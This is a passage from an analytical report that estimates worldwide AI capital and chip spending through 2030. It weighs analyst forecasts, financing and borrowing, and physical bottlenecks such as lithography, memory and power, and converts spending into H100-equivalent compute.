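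The second step applies the chip shares estimated from current spending, which are about 40% for AI data centers and 25% for the hyperscalers' total capex. Forecasts that cover all data centers require a share between these two. In McKinsey's forecast, AI accounts for $5.2 trillion of the $6.7 trillion invested in data centers, or 78%. Taking 40% of that 78% gives a chip share of 31% for all data centers.

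| Forecast | Spending in 2030 | Chip share | Spending on AI chips in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, four companies | $1.05–1.3 trillion | 25% | $260–325 billion |
| Analyst consensus, hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion | 25% | $300 billion |
| PwC and Oxford Economics | $1.1 trillion | 31% | $340 billion |
| JPMorgan | $1.1–1.25 trillion | 40% | $440–500 billion |
| McKinsey, middle scenario | $1.3 trillion | 40% | $520 billion |
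| Dell'Oro, early 2026 | $1.7 trillion | 31% | $530 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, whole industry | $1.6 trillion | 40% | $630 billion |
| Dell'Oro, August 2026 | $3 trillion | 31% | $930 billion |
| Nvidia | $3–4 trillion | 40% | $1.2–1.6 trillion |
| SemiAnalysis | $4.2 trillion | 40% | $1.7 trillion |

The first two rows leave out everyone except the hyperscalers, so they are not estimates for the world.

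The chip shares are also uncertain. If chips made up 30% to 50% of spending in McKinsey's middle scenario, instead of 40%, they would cost $390 billion to $650 billion. Goldman's industry model suggests a higher share, 54% of total spending or about $860 billion in 2030, if chips make up 80% of the model's hardware spending, as they do of Nvidia's data center revenue.

Dell'Oro also expects sales of data center chips and components to reach $1.8 trillion by 2030. That market includes memory, storage, CPUs and network cards, according to Pipeline's *Dell'Oro Group Predicts $1.8 Trillion Data Center IT Market*. AI chips at $930 billion would be about half of it, which is plausible.

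### How the forecasts compare with 2027

TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is higher than several of the forecasts for 2030. In October 2026 it projected that its nine cloud providers would raise capex 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. It had previously expected 50% growth, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that hyperscaler capex will pass $1.3 trillion by 2027. Both figures are above the $1.2 trillion that the analysts in Vanguard's chart expect in 2030, although the groups of companies may differ.

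Nvidia's outlook is a more direct check on chip spending. In August 2026 it told investors to expect revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, which runs from roughly February 2027 to January 2028. Analysts had expected 44%, or about $570 billion in revenue (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). In November, Nvidia raised its outlook to about 75%, citing rising demand and more support from its suppliers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*).

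Turning that growth rate into a sum requires Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027, which has not ended yet. Nvidia reported $96.2 billion for the second quarter and $115.8 billion for the third, and it expects about $130 billion for the fourth. First-quarter revenue was about $82 billion, assuming that other products added $6 billion to $7 billion to data center sales of $75 billion. The calculation then runs as follows:

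- The four quarters add up to about $424 billion.
- Growth of 75% brings fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion.
- Data center products make up 93% of that, or about $690 billion.
- Compute makes up 80% of data center revenue, or about $550 billion.
- Adding other companies' chips, at a little over a fifth of Nvidia's compute revenue, gives about $670 billion.

Worldwide spending on AI chips would therefore be about twice the $330 billion or so spent in the year to October 2026. It would also be more than the $520 billion that McKinsey's middle scenario implies for 2030, and more than the amounts implied by JPMorgan's and PwC's forecasts.

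TrendForce's server forecast supports this estimate. It puts AI server revenue at nearly $920 billion in 2027, up from about $479 billion in 2026. Chips at $670 billion would make up 73% of the 2027 figure. In Bernstein's breakdown, GPUs account for about two thirds of the cost of the computing hardware in a rack, so the estimate may be slightly high.

The forecasts for 2027 put the forecasts for 2030 into three groups:

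- **Already overtaken.** These are PwC's $1.1 trillion, the analyst consensus and McKinsey's middle scenario. JPMorgan's total also looks too low, since TrendForce's nine companies would spend more in 2027 than it leaves per year for the whole world's AI capex after that. PwC's figure was too low from the start. It has about $800 billion for all data centers in 2026, while Goldman expects AI investment alone to exceed $1 trillion.
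- **Close to being overtaken.** Goldman's industry model implies Nvidia data center revenue of about $500 billion in 2027 and $700 billion in 2029. Nvidia's outlook would bring it to nearly the 2029 level two years early. TrendForce's figure for AI servers in 2027 is also close to Goldman's hardware spending for 2029, which is $934 billion.
- **Still well above 2027 spending.** These are Dell'Oro's revised forecast, Nvidia's $3 trillion to $4 trillion, and SemiAnalysis's forecast. McKinsey's high scenario is only moderately above it, with about $790 billion of chips in 2030.

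All of this depends on forecasts for 2027 that could be wrong. Nvidia has some evidence for its outlook. It had $390 billion in supply commitments as of October 2026, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on December 1 that demand still exceeded supply. She also reaffirmed the forecast of 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026).

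Some of the growth in 2027 will come from higher prices. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise by more than 90% but shipments by only about 36%, so the average server would bring in about 41% more. Newer servers do more work, which explains part of the increase, but TrendForce also blames shortages of components, especially memory.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August 2026 that two common types of memory chip, DRAM and NAND flash, would take up 47% of the big cloud providers' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If so, the providers' spending on everything else would fall in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's outlook, even if the estimate includes the memory inside the servers and GPUs that they buy. The 68% is probably too high, but if memory stays expensive, spending could still reach the 2030 forecasts while buying less computing power than the forecasters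 expected.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

The low and high forecasts differ mostly because they assume different amounts of new capacity. McKinsey expects 31 GW of AI capacity to be added in 2030, and Goldman's industry model implies about 40 GW. SemiAnalysis expects 90 to 100 GW in 2029. Spending per gigawatt added differs much less, at about $42 billion for McKinsey, $39 billion for Goldman and $44 billion for SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's forecast for annual spending is 3.2 times McKinsey's, and its forecast for capacity additions is about 3.1 times as large.

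These estimates may not cover exactly the same costs. Patel said at one point that $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt pays only for the servers and networking, which would make his total higher. But the estimates for current data centers differ by less than a factor of two, from Bernstein's $35 billion per gigawatt to Nvidia's $50 billion to $60 billion. At Nvidia's estimate, spending $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year would add 50 to 80 GW a year.

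An outside estimate of power demand supports the lower capacity figures. Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, expects demand from data centers of all kinds to rise from 104 GW in 2025 to 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW by 2030. The 28 GW increase in 2026 is close to SemiAnalysis's 30 GW for AI alone. But Gartner's figures imply increases of only about 40 GW a year from 2027 to 2030, whereas SemiAnalysis forecasts more than 200 GW of additions in the three years to 2029, an average of more than 65 GW a year.

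At $44 billion per gigawatt, adding 40 GW would cost about $1.8 trillion. If the same capacity cost $3 trillion, the price would be $75 billion per gigawatt. So Dell'Oro and Nvidia can be right about 2030 only if data centers get much more power than Gartner expects, costs per gigawatt rise sharply, or there is some combination of the two.

The other big difference is whether spending keeps growing after 2027. The analyst consensus has hyperscaler capex growing by about 3% a year from 2027 to 2030, and Goldman's industry model has AI investment growing by 16% a year. Starting from the $1.5 trillion that TrendForce expects its nine companies to spend in 2027, the growth rates needed to reach the higher forecasts are not especially large:

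| Annual growth from 2027 to 2030 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1.5 trillion |
| 16% | $2.3 trillion |
| 26% | $3.0 trillion |
| 39% | $4.0 trillion |
| 60%, as expected in 2027 | $6.1 trillion |

These sums leave out other buyers, so the whole industry could reach $3 trillion with slower growth. Even the highest forecasts assume that growth slows considerably. If chip spending stayed at its estimated 2027 level of $670 billion, it would still be higher in 2030 than most of the lower forecasts imply. A reasonable range for chip spending in 2030 is therefore $0.7 trillion to $1.7 trillion, unless spending falls after 2027.

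Restrictions on chips could cause such a fall. PwC's central scenario assumes that chips can cross borders fairly freely. Oxford Economics also modeled a scenario in which US–China export controls escalate to the level of a full trade war and stay there. In that scenario, annual data center capex in 2030 is roughly $550 billion, about half the central figure. It recovers as supply chains adapt, and by 2050 it is 8% higher than in the central scenario.

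## How far can the forecasts be trusted?

Most forecasts of AI spending since 2024 have been too low, some by almost half within about a year. That record comes entirely from a boom, so it is a poor guide to when growth will slow. Money is already tighter, because in 2026 the largest buyers' capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time. By 2030, chip factories could probably supply more capacity than buyers can be sure of powering or paying for.

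### How earlier forecasts turned out

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that worldwide AI investment would double every year. His table in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, runs from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Goldman Sachs now expects more than $1 trillion in 2026, over twice his forecast.

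The Swiss bank UBS had 17 more months of data, but its forecasts were little better. In November 2025, its *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* raised the forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 from $500 billion to $571 billion and projected $1.3 trillion for 2030. The nine cloud providers that TrendForce tracks may exceed that 2030 figure on their own in 2027.

Forecasts for the hyperscalers were too low as well. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put the prevailing forecast for the five largest at more than $600 billion in 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

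| Forecast for 2026 | Made in | Amount | Later estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, AI investment worldwide | June 2024 | $500 billion | More than $1 trillion |
| UBS, AI capex worldwide | November 2025 | $571 billion | More than $1 trillion |
| IEEE ComSoc, capex of five hyperscalers | December 2025 | More than $600 billion | $720–740 billion for four of them |
| Analyst consensus, from The Next Web | January 2026 | $485 billion | $730 billion |

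Even the companies underestimated their own spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The total rose from a little over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. In October the top of the range fell to $740 billion because Microsoft's outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late.

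Forecasts for 2030 are even less stable. Dell'Oro raised its forecast by more than 75% between early 2026 and August, so its current figure could easily be wrong by a similar amount.

Forecasts of AI progress and revenue show a similar pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with the results. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July.

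Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very fast progress toward superintelligence. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to roughly 75%. Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

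The run of low forecasts doesn't show that the next one will be low. Forecasters made all these errors during the same boom, so the errors are closer to one observation than to several. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. That method gives forecasts that are too low while the fast trend lasts and too high once it ends. Forecasters who have since learned to trust the fast trend will overestimate by more when it ends.

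Spending cannot keep doubling every year indefinitely. At that rate, it would grow from $1 trillion in 2026 to $16 trillion in 2030. Aschenbrenner calculated that even $8 trillion would require as much electricity as the United States now produces and four times TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity.

### How much revenue the spending needs

A data center breaks even if its yearly income covers the running costs, repays the purchase price over the life of the equipment and gives investors a return. For a return *r* and a life of *n* years, the yearly payment on each dollar invested is *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). At a 10% return, that is 26 cents for a chip that lasts five years and 12 cents for a building that lasts twenty.

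Capex of $3 trillion in 2030 would be at the bottom of Nvidia's range. On McKinsey's split, $1.8 trillion (60%) would go to chips and other computing hardware, and $1.2 trillion to buildings, power and cooling. Running costs would be about $71 billion a year at the ratio in Epoch AI's cost model.

Data center owners rent capacity to AI developers, who sell services that run on it. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel estimates that Anthropic needs about $40 billion of compute to generate $60 billion of revenue. If compute takes the same two thirds of revenue across the industry, the remaining third has to cover salaries, other costs and profit.

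| Yearly cost of the capex made in 2030 | Hardware lasts 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $724 billion | $475 billion | $370 billion |
| Buildings, power and cooling | $141 billion | $141 billion | $141 billion |
| Running costs | $71 billion | $71 billion | $71 billion |
| Total for the owner | $936 billion | $687 billion | $582 billion |
| Sales needed from final customers | $1.40 trillion | $1.03 trillion | $0.87 trillion |

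With a five-year life, each dollar of capex requires about 34 cents of sales a year. The table covers only one year's purchases. If AI capex grew by the same percentage each year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to $3 trillion in 2030, it would total about $9.3 trillion over the five years, and sales would have to reach about $3.2 trillion a year by the end of 2030.

That is 32 times the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, and about 2.5% of world output by the measure UBS uses. If the two companies had to earn all of it, their revenue would need to slightly more than double every year. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to around $65 billion in September 2026. Other companies would also earn part of the total, including Meta, which uses AI mostly to sell more advertising. Aschenbrenner argues that the market is big enough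 because white-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so automating even a fraction of their work would pay for the investment.

The chips' useful life is the most disputed input. Google assumes six years for servers and networking equipment, while the investor Michael Burry has argued for three or less. Patel favors the longer estimates. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and some AI developers have signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that were already about two years old.

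Patel says this is because new chips are scarce and companies can earn more by running better models on old ones. Without shortages, he calculates, newer generations would push the H100's price down to about $0.70 an hour in 2027, half the cost of owning one. A very large increase in chip supply could therefore shorten the useful life of chips that companies already own, making the spending in the highest forecasts harder to pay for than it appears from the table.

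Current growth in cloud revenue is roughly in line with break-even. According to Lu, cloud revenue in the three months to September 2026 was $46 billion at Amazon, $33 billion at Microsoft's Azure and $31 billion at Google. Their growth rates imply that combined annualized revenue was about $155 billion higher than a year earlier. The three parent companies plan about $590 billion of capex for 2026, which would cost roughly $135 billion a year at the five-year rate for owners.

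The comparison makes the companies' position look somewhat stronger than it is. They also have to pay for staff and software out of cloud revenue, and Google's cloud revenue includes sales of TPU systems. Some of the remaining revenue comes from AI developers that are spending their investors' money.

### Cash flow and borrowing

In June 2026 Epoch AI extended two trends for the five American hyperscalers. Their cash capex had grown by about 70% a year since early 2023, and their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, by about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI warned that a different starting date for the trends could move this point by a quarter either way.

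The forecast was right for the five companies as a group. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) puts their combined capex at $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and their operating cash flow at $542.9 billion. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, the companies had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. Its trends implied that Alphabet would start spending more than it took in early in 2027 and that Meta would follow in the third quarter of that year, but both were already doing so in the third quarter of 2026. A large fine and a build-up of TPU inventory added to Alphabet's shortfall. Amazon had the largest shortfall, at about $33.5 billion, while Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over.

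The companies have responded by returning less to shareholders and raising more outside money. The five cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion over the nine months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) reports that Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share offering in June. In October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. scenarica's newsletter piece *The Crossover* cites a Morgan Stanley projection of $570 billion in AI-related bond sales for 2026. By comparison, the five companies sold $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024.

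None of this means the companies are running out of money. Meta, for example, still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). S&P expects the cash flow of the six large companies it follows to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the build-out doesn't yet have the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. The main risk it identifies is that companies are shifting from cash to debt before returns have justified the spending.

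Cash flow also gives a rough test of the 2030 forecasts. The five companies' operating cash flow is running at about $725 billion a year. Another four years of 23% growth would bring it to about $1.7 trillion in 2030, enough to cover analysts' consensus forecast of $1.2 trillion in hyperscaler capex. Worldwide spending of $3 trillion or more would need large sums from other buyers or a lot of borrowing.

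### When sellers back their customers' debts

Some of the borrowing for AI chips already depends on companies that profit from selling them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to provide Anthropic with more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Google's supplier Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

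Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without the guarantee pays 8.5%. The difference gives a rough idea of what the guarantee is worth, though part of it is due to the guaranteed lenders also being repaid first.

The buildings have a similar arrangement. Five projects have raised $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of data centers, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and provide to Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay.

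Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the growth of leading AI companies' compute in the near term, because Anthropic announced this build-out when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The financing is good evidence that lenders will fund AI when a strong company shares the risk, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise, since only 13% of the TPU debt lacks Broadcom's protection.

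Broadcom and its partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW by 2028. With the same protection per gigawatt, Broadcom's guarantees would total about $600 billion. In an AI slump, Broadcom would then have to pay its customers' debts just as its own sales were falling.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on October 29, after the company reported the cash shortfall. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to nearly 12% below its record of October 6. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 9% that day and AMD's fell 17%.

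The immediate cause of the selloff was the Democrats' win in the midterm elections, which led investors to expect closer scrutiny of AI and data centers. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the fall to voters' rejection of data centers two days earlier. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. It also cites an estimate by UBS analysts that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028.

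A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for companies to raise money, though it doesn't cancel any orders, and Nvidia has since reaffirmed its revenue forecast. A company that sells shares after a fall has to give up more ownership to raise the same sum. The price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave, which borrows heavily, rose to a record on November 5.

Existing contracts would slow any cutback. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, including energy and inventory as well as equipment. These commitments cover several years, so they support spending for a while but would become a burden if demand fell.

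### Physical limits

Even with unlimited money, the industry could build only as much as its suppliers can support. Patel expects chipmaking equipment to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. The scarcest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Patel says it can build about 70 a year now and only a little over 100 a year by 2030, because many parts come from small, highly specialized suppliers.

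His calculation starts from the wafers needed for 1 GW of Nvidia's Rubin chips:

- The processors need about 55,000 wafers of TSMC's 3-nanometer type. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1 million passes.
- Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million passes.
- One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.
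- By 2030 the world would have about 700 machines, enough for 200 GW a year if they made nothing but AI chips.

Phones, computers and cars need advanced chips too. If AI had half the machines, the limit would be 100 GW a year, which is close to what SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add in 2029. Patel's calculation leaves out future improvements in the machines, so the true limit could be higher.

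Chipmaking machines also need factories to house them. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that TSMC could make 2.2 million of its two most advanced types of wafer a year, and that leading-edge production would grow by 5% to 20% a year. At those rates, TSMC would make 2.9 million to 6.6 million of these wafers in 2030. At Patel's 61,000 processor wafers per gigawatt, that would support 48 to 108 GW a year, again only if every wafer went to AI. To reach 100 GW and still serve its other customers, TSMC would have to expand faster than Epoch AI assumed.

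Memory is harder to estimate. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM mounted beside the processor. Each gigawatt takes about 170,000 DRAM wafers, nearly three times the number of processor wafers. Epoch AI cited a forecast that HBM output would grow by 45% a year from 2023 to 2028. SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add 30 GW in 2026. If there is enough HBM for that, four more years of 45% growth would allow the industry to add about 130 GW in 2030.

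The real figure may be lower, because much of the early growth came from switching factories from ordinary DRAM. Patel thinks little more capacity can be taken from phones and computers, and the steep rise in memory prices supports his view.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into a single unit. It was a serious bottleneck in 2024, when TSMC was more than doubling its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI found that capacity had recently grown by 30% to 100% a year and that TSMC planned 60% a year through 2026. From the same 30 GW base, annual growth of 30% would allow about 86 GW in 2030, and 60% would allow nearly 200 GW. Packaging is simpler than making chips, and suppliers can expand it faster, so it is unlikely to be the tightest limit for long.

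Estimates of power vary most. In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before chips. Its central projection was that US data centers of all kinds would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, or about 8 GW a year. Patel estimates US additions at about 20 GW in 2026 alone, so the power forecast was too low as well. Gartner's more recent projection works out to about 40 GW a year for all data centers worldwide from 2027 to 2030.

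Companies can build their own gas power plants if the grid can't supply them. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that plants for 100 GW would cost about $100 billion, or roughly $1 billion per gigawatt. A one-gigawatt data center costs more than $40 billion, so companies can easily afford to overpay for electricity. Turbines, grid connections, permits and local consent are harder to get quickly. Patel says that part of Google's capex for 2026 went on deposits for turbines it will receive in 2028 and 2029.

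| Limit | Basis of the estimate | New capacity possible in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 700 machines, half of them for AI | 100 GW |
| Advanced wafers | 5–20% growth a year from 2024, all for AI | 48–108 GW |
| Memory | 45% growth a year from 2026 | 130 GW |
| Packaging | 30–60% growth a year from 2026 | 86–197 GW |
| Power | Gartner, all data centers | 40 GW |

### Which limit comes first, and a range for 2030

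Sources disagree about the main bottleneck, partly because they are discussing different years and different kinds of company. The Information named capital in its write-up of a panel it hosted with three executives from companies that rent out AI chips. Patel says it is chipmaking equipment, and Epoch AI named power in a 2024 study. Small cloud firms with weak credit already struggle to borrow, while in 2026 Microsoft had the money but was waiting for buildings. Equipment becomes the main bottleneck only if the industry keeps growing fast enough to need about 100 GW a year.

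At $44 billion per gigawatt, 100 GW would cost $4.4 trillion. The five hyperscalers' projected cash flow of $1.7 trillion would pay for about 38 GW. Customers outside Nvidia's Hyperscale group account for about 46% of its data center sales. If they kept that share and could borrow enough, total spending would be about $3.1 trillion, enough for 70 GW. On these figures, money and power would run short before lithography capacity. Patel's view would be right if AI revenue grew fast enough to pay for much more.

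Like Nvidia, SemiAnalysis and UBS gain from high forecasts. SemiAnalysis sells data about the industry, and UBS used its forecast to encourage clients to buy AI shares. Investors who have bet against those shares gain from low forecasts. These interests are a reason to check the assumptions, but they don't show which way a forecast will be wrong. UBS, for example, had a reason to forecast high, but its forecast was far too low.

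Worldwide AI capex in 2030 will most likely be about $1.8 trillion to $3.1 trillion. The lower figure would pay for the 40 GW a year in Gartner's power projection, and the upper one for the 70 GW that cash flow might support. At 40% of the cost, AI chips would account for $0.7 trillion to $1.2 trillion.

A wider range should allow for both a slump and faster growth. If revenue disappoints and lenders pull back, spending could return to its 2026 level of about $1 trillion, including $400 billion for chips. If revenue keeps more than doubling and power plants arrive on time, the industry could add 90 GW at a cost of about $4 trillion, including $1.6 trillion for chips.

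## How much computing power would the money buy?

If AI chips keep getting cheaper at their long-run rate, spending $400 billion to $1.6 trillion on them in 2030 would buy the equivalent of about 120 million to 485 million Nvidia H100s. All the AI chips sold before 2026 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Even the low figure for 2030, based on chip spending no higher than in 2026, is six times that total.

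### From dollars to H100-equivalents

The conversion is a single division:

compute bought in a year = spending on chips ÷ price of one H100e

The price falls over time. If performance per dollar doubles every *d* years, a price of *p* becomes *p* × 2^(−*t*/*d*) after *t* years.

The starting price comes from Epoch AI's sales data, which list the computing power and cost of each type of chip by quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, sales totaled 3.9 million H100e for $51 billion, or about $13,100 per H100e. Prices varied widely between chips. Huawei's 910C, for example, cost about $26,000 per H100e, roughly five times as much as Google's TPUv7.

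If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, Epoch AI's long-run rate, the price of an H100e would fall to a quarter of its 2025 level by 2030, or about $3,300. At that price, $400 billion would buy about 121 million H100e, and $1.6 trillion would buy about 485 million.

| Chip spending in 2030 | H100e bought in 2030 | Multiple of all sales before 2026 | Total sold by the end of 2030 |
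|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 trillion | 120 million | 6 | 0.4 billion |
| $0.7 trillion | 210 million | 11 | 0.6 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | 365 million | 18 | 0.8 billion |
| $1.6 trillion | 485 million | 24 | 1.0 billion |

The two middle rows show the most likely range for spending. The last column assumes that chip spending starts at $400 billion in 2026 and changes by the same percentage every year.

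In the sales data, Nvidia's and Google's chips cost an average of about $25,200 per H100e in the third quarter of 2023 and $13,600 two years later. Compute per dollar rose by 36% a year over that period, slightly faster than the 32% that the long-run rate implies. At 36% a year, the price in 2030 would be about $2,800, and the same money would buy a sixth more compute than at 32%.

Progress could also slow. Some past gains came from using shorter numbers, since halving the length of each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI finds that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room to shrink further. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and memory prices have risen steeply. If performance per dollar took five years to double, an H100e would cost about $6,600 in 2030, and the spending in the table would buy half as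 much computing power.

A shift toward custom chips would lower the average price. Google's and Amazon's chips supplied 30% of the new compute in the third quarter of 2025. If they had supplied half at the same prices, the average would have been about $10,800 per H100e, a sixth lower. Google's share could well grow, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's.

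Computation per watt has improved at about the same rate as computation per dollar. A given budget therefore buys more computation than it used to, but the chips it buys need roughly the same amount of power.

### The world's stock of compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100e. Those chips would draw over 10 GW, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that sales had reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

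Some of those chips were not yet running at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were in operation if chips take three months to enter service after they are sold, and about 12 million if they take six. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, but Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, so the full delay could be longer.

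Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that world compute has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or doubled about every seven months. This overstates the current pace because the trend is fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, including 2023, when a surge set off by the release of ChatGPT made quarterly additions grow roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI finds that additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock still tripled in 2025 because slower growth in sales takes time to affect it.

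Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing power grew 2.6 times in the latest year. If that year ran to the end of September 2026, the total rose from about 16 million H100e to about 42 million.

Buyers spent about $330 billion on chips over nearly the same period, so those 26 million additional H100e cost about $12,700 each, only slightly less than the $13,100 of a year earlier. The comparison is rough, but a year with little improvement is plausible. Prices per unit of compute tend to fall in steps as each new generation of chips arrives, and Nvidia was selling mostly Blackwell chips throughout the period and had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July.

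None of the spending forecasts is high enough to sustain growth of 3.3 times a year until 2030. At that rate, the total would rise from 20 million H100e to 7.8 billion by the end of 2030, and the final year's purchases alone would cost $18 trillion at $3,300 per H100e. The totals in the table require growth of only 1.8 to 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected growth of 2.3 times a year, which would give about 1.3 billion H100e, somewhat above the highest total in the table.

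### How new the stock is

Fast growth means that most of the world's compute is new. Suppose that the stock multiplies by *g* every year and that no chips retire. If the stock is *S* now, it was *S*/*g* a year ago. Buyers must have added the difference, *S* − *S*/*g*, during the year, so the share bought in the last year is

1 − 1/*g*

By the same reasoning, the share bought in the last *k* years is 1 − 1/*g*^*k*, so at any time half the stock was bought within the most recent doubling period.

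| Yearly growth (*g*) | Bought in the last year | In the last two years | In the last three years | Half the stock is newer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3, the trend since 2022 | 70% | 91% | 97% | 7 months |
| 2.6, the latest year | 62% | 85% | 94% | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 21 months |

Retirements make the stock newer still. If a fraction *r* of last year's chips goes out of service, buyers have to replace those chips as well as expand the stock, and the share bought in the last year becomes 1 − (1 − *r*)/*g*. Retiring 10% a year raises the share from 70% to 73% when *g* is 3.3, but from 33% to 40% when *g* is 1.5. If the stock stopped growing, every purchase would be a replacement and the share would equal *r*.

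Chip retirements have so far had little effect on total computing power. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100e sold by Nvidia and Google before 2024. Scrapping all of it would have reduced the total at the end of 2025 by only about 8%.

Old chips also stay useful after developers stop training their best models on them, because they can still run finished models or train smaller ones. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

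The stock of AI compute will probably be older in 2030 than it is now. On the spending paths in the table, 2030 purchases would account for 30% to 48% of all the compute sold by the end of that year. The low figure comes from flat spending, which still adds compute as chips improve, but each year's purchases make up a smaller share of the total.

### The largest training run in 2030

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 400 times that used for Grok 4, the largest training run whose size is known. The increase in compute over GPT-4 would be about as large as GPT-4's increase over GPT-2, a 2019 model that could produce only rudimentary text.

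Epoch AI worked out the power for such a run from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Counting cooling and other equipment, those chips needed about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power required:

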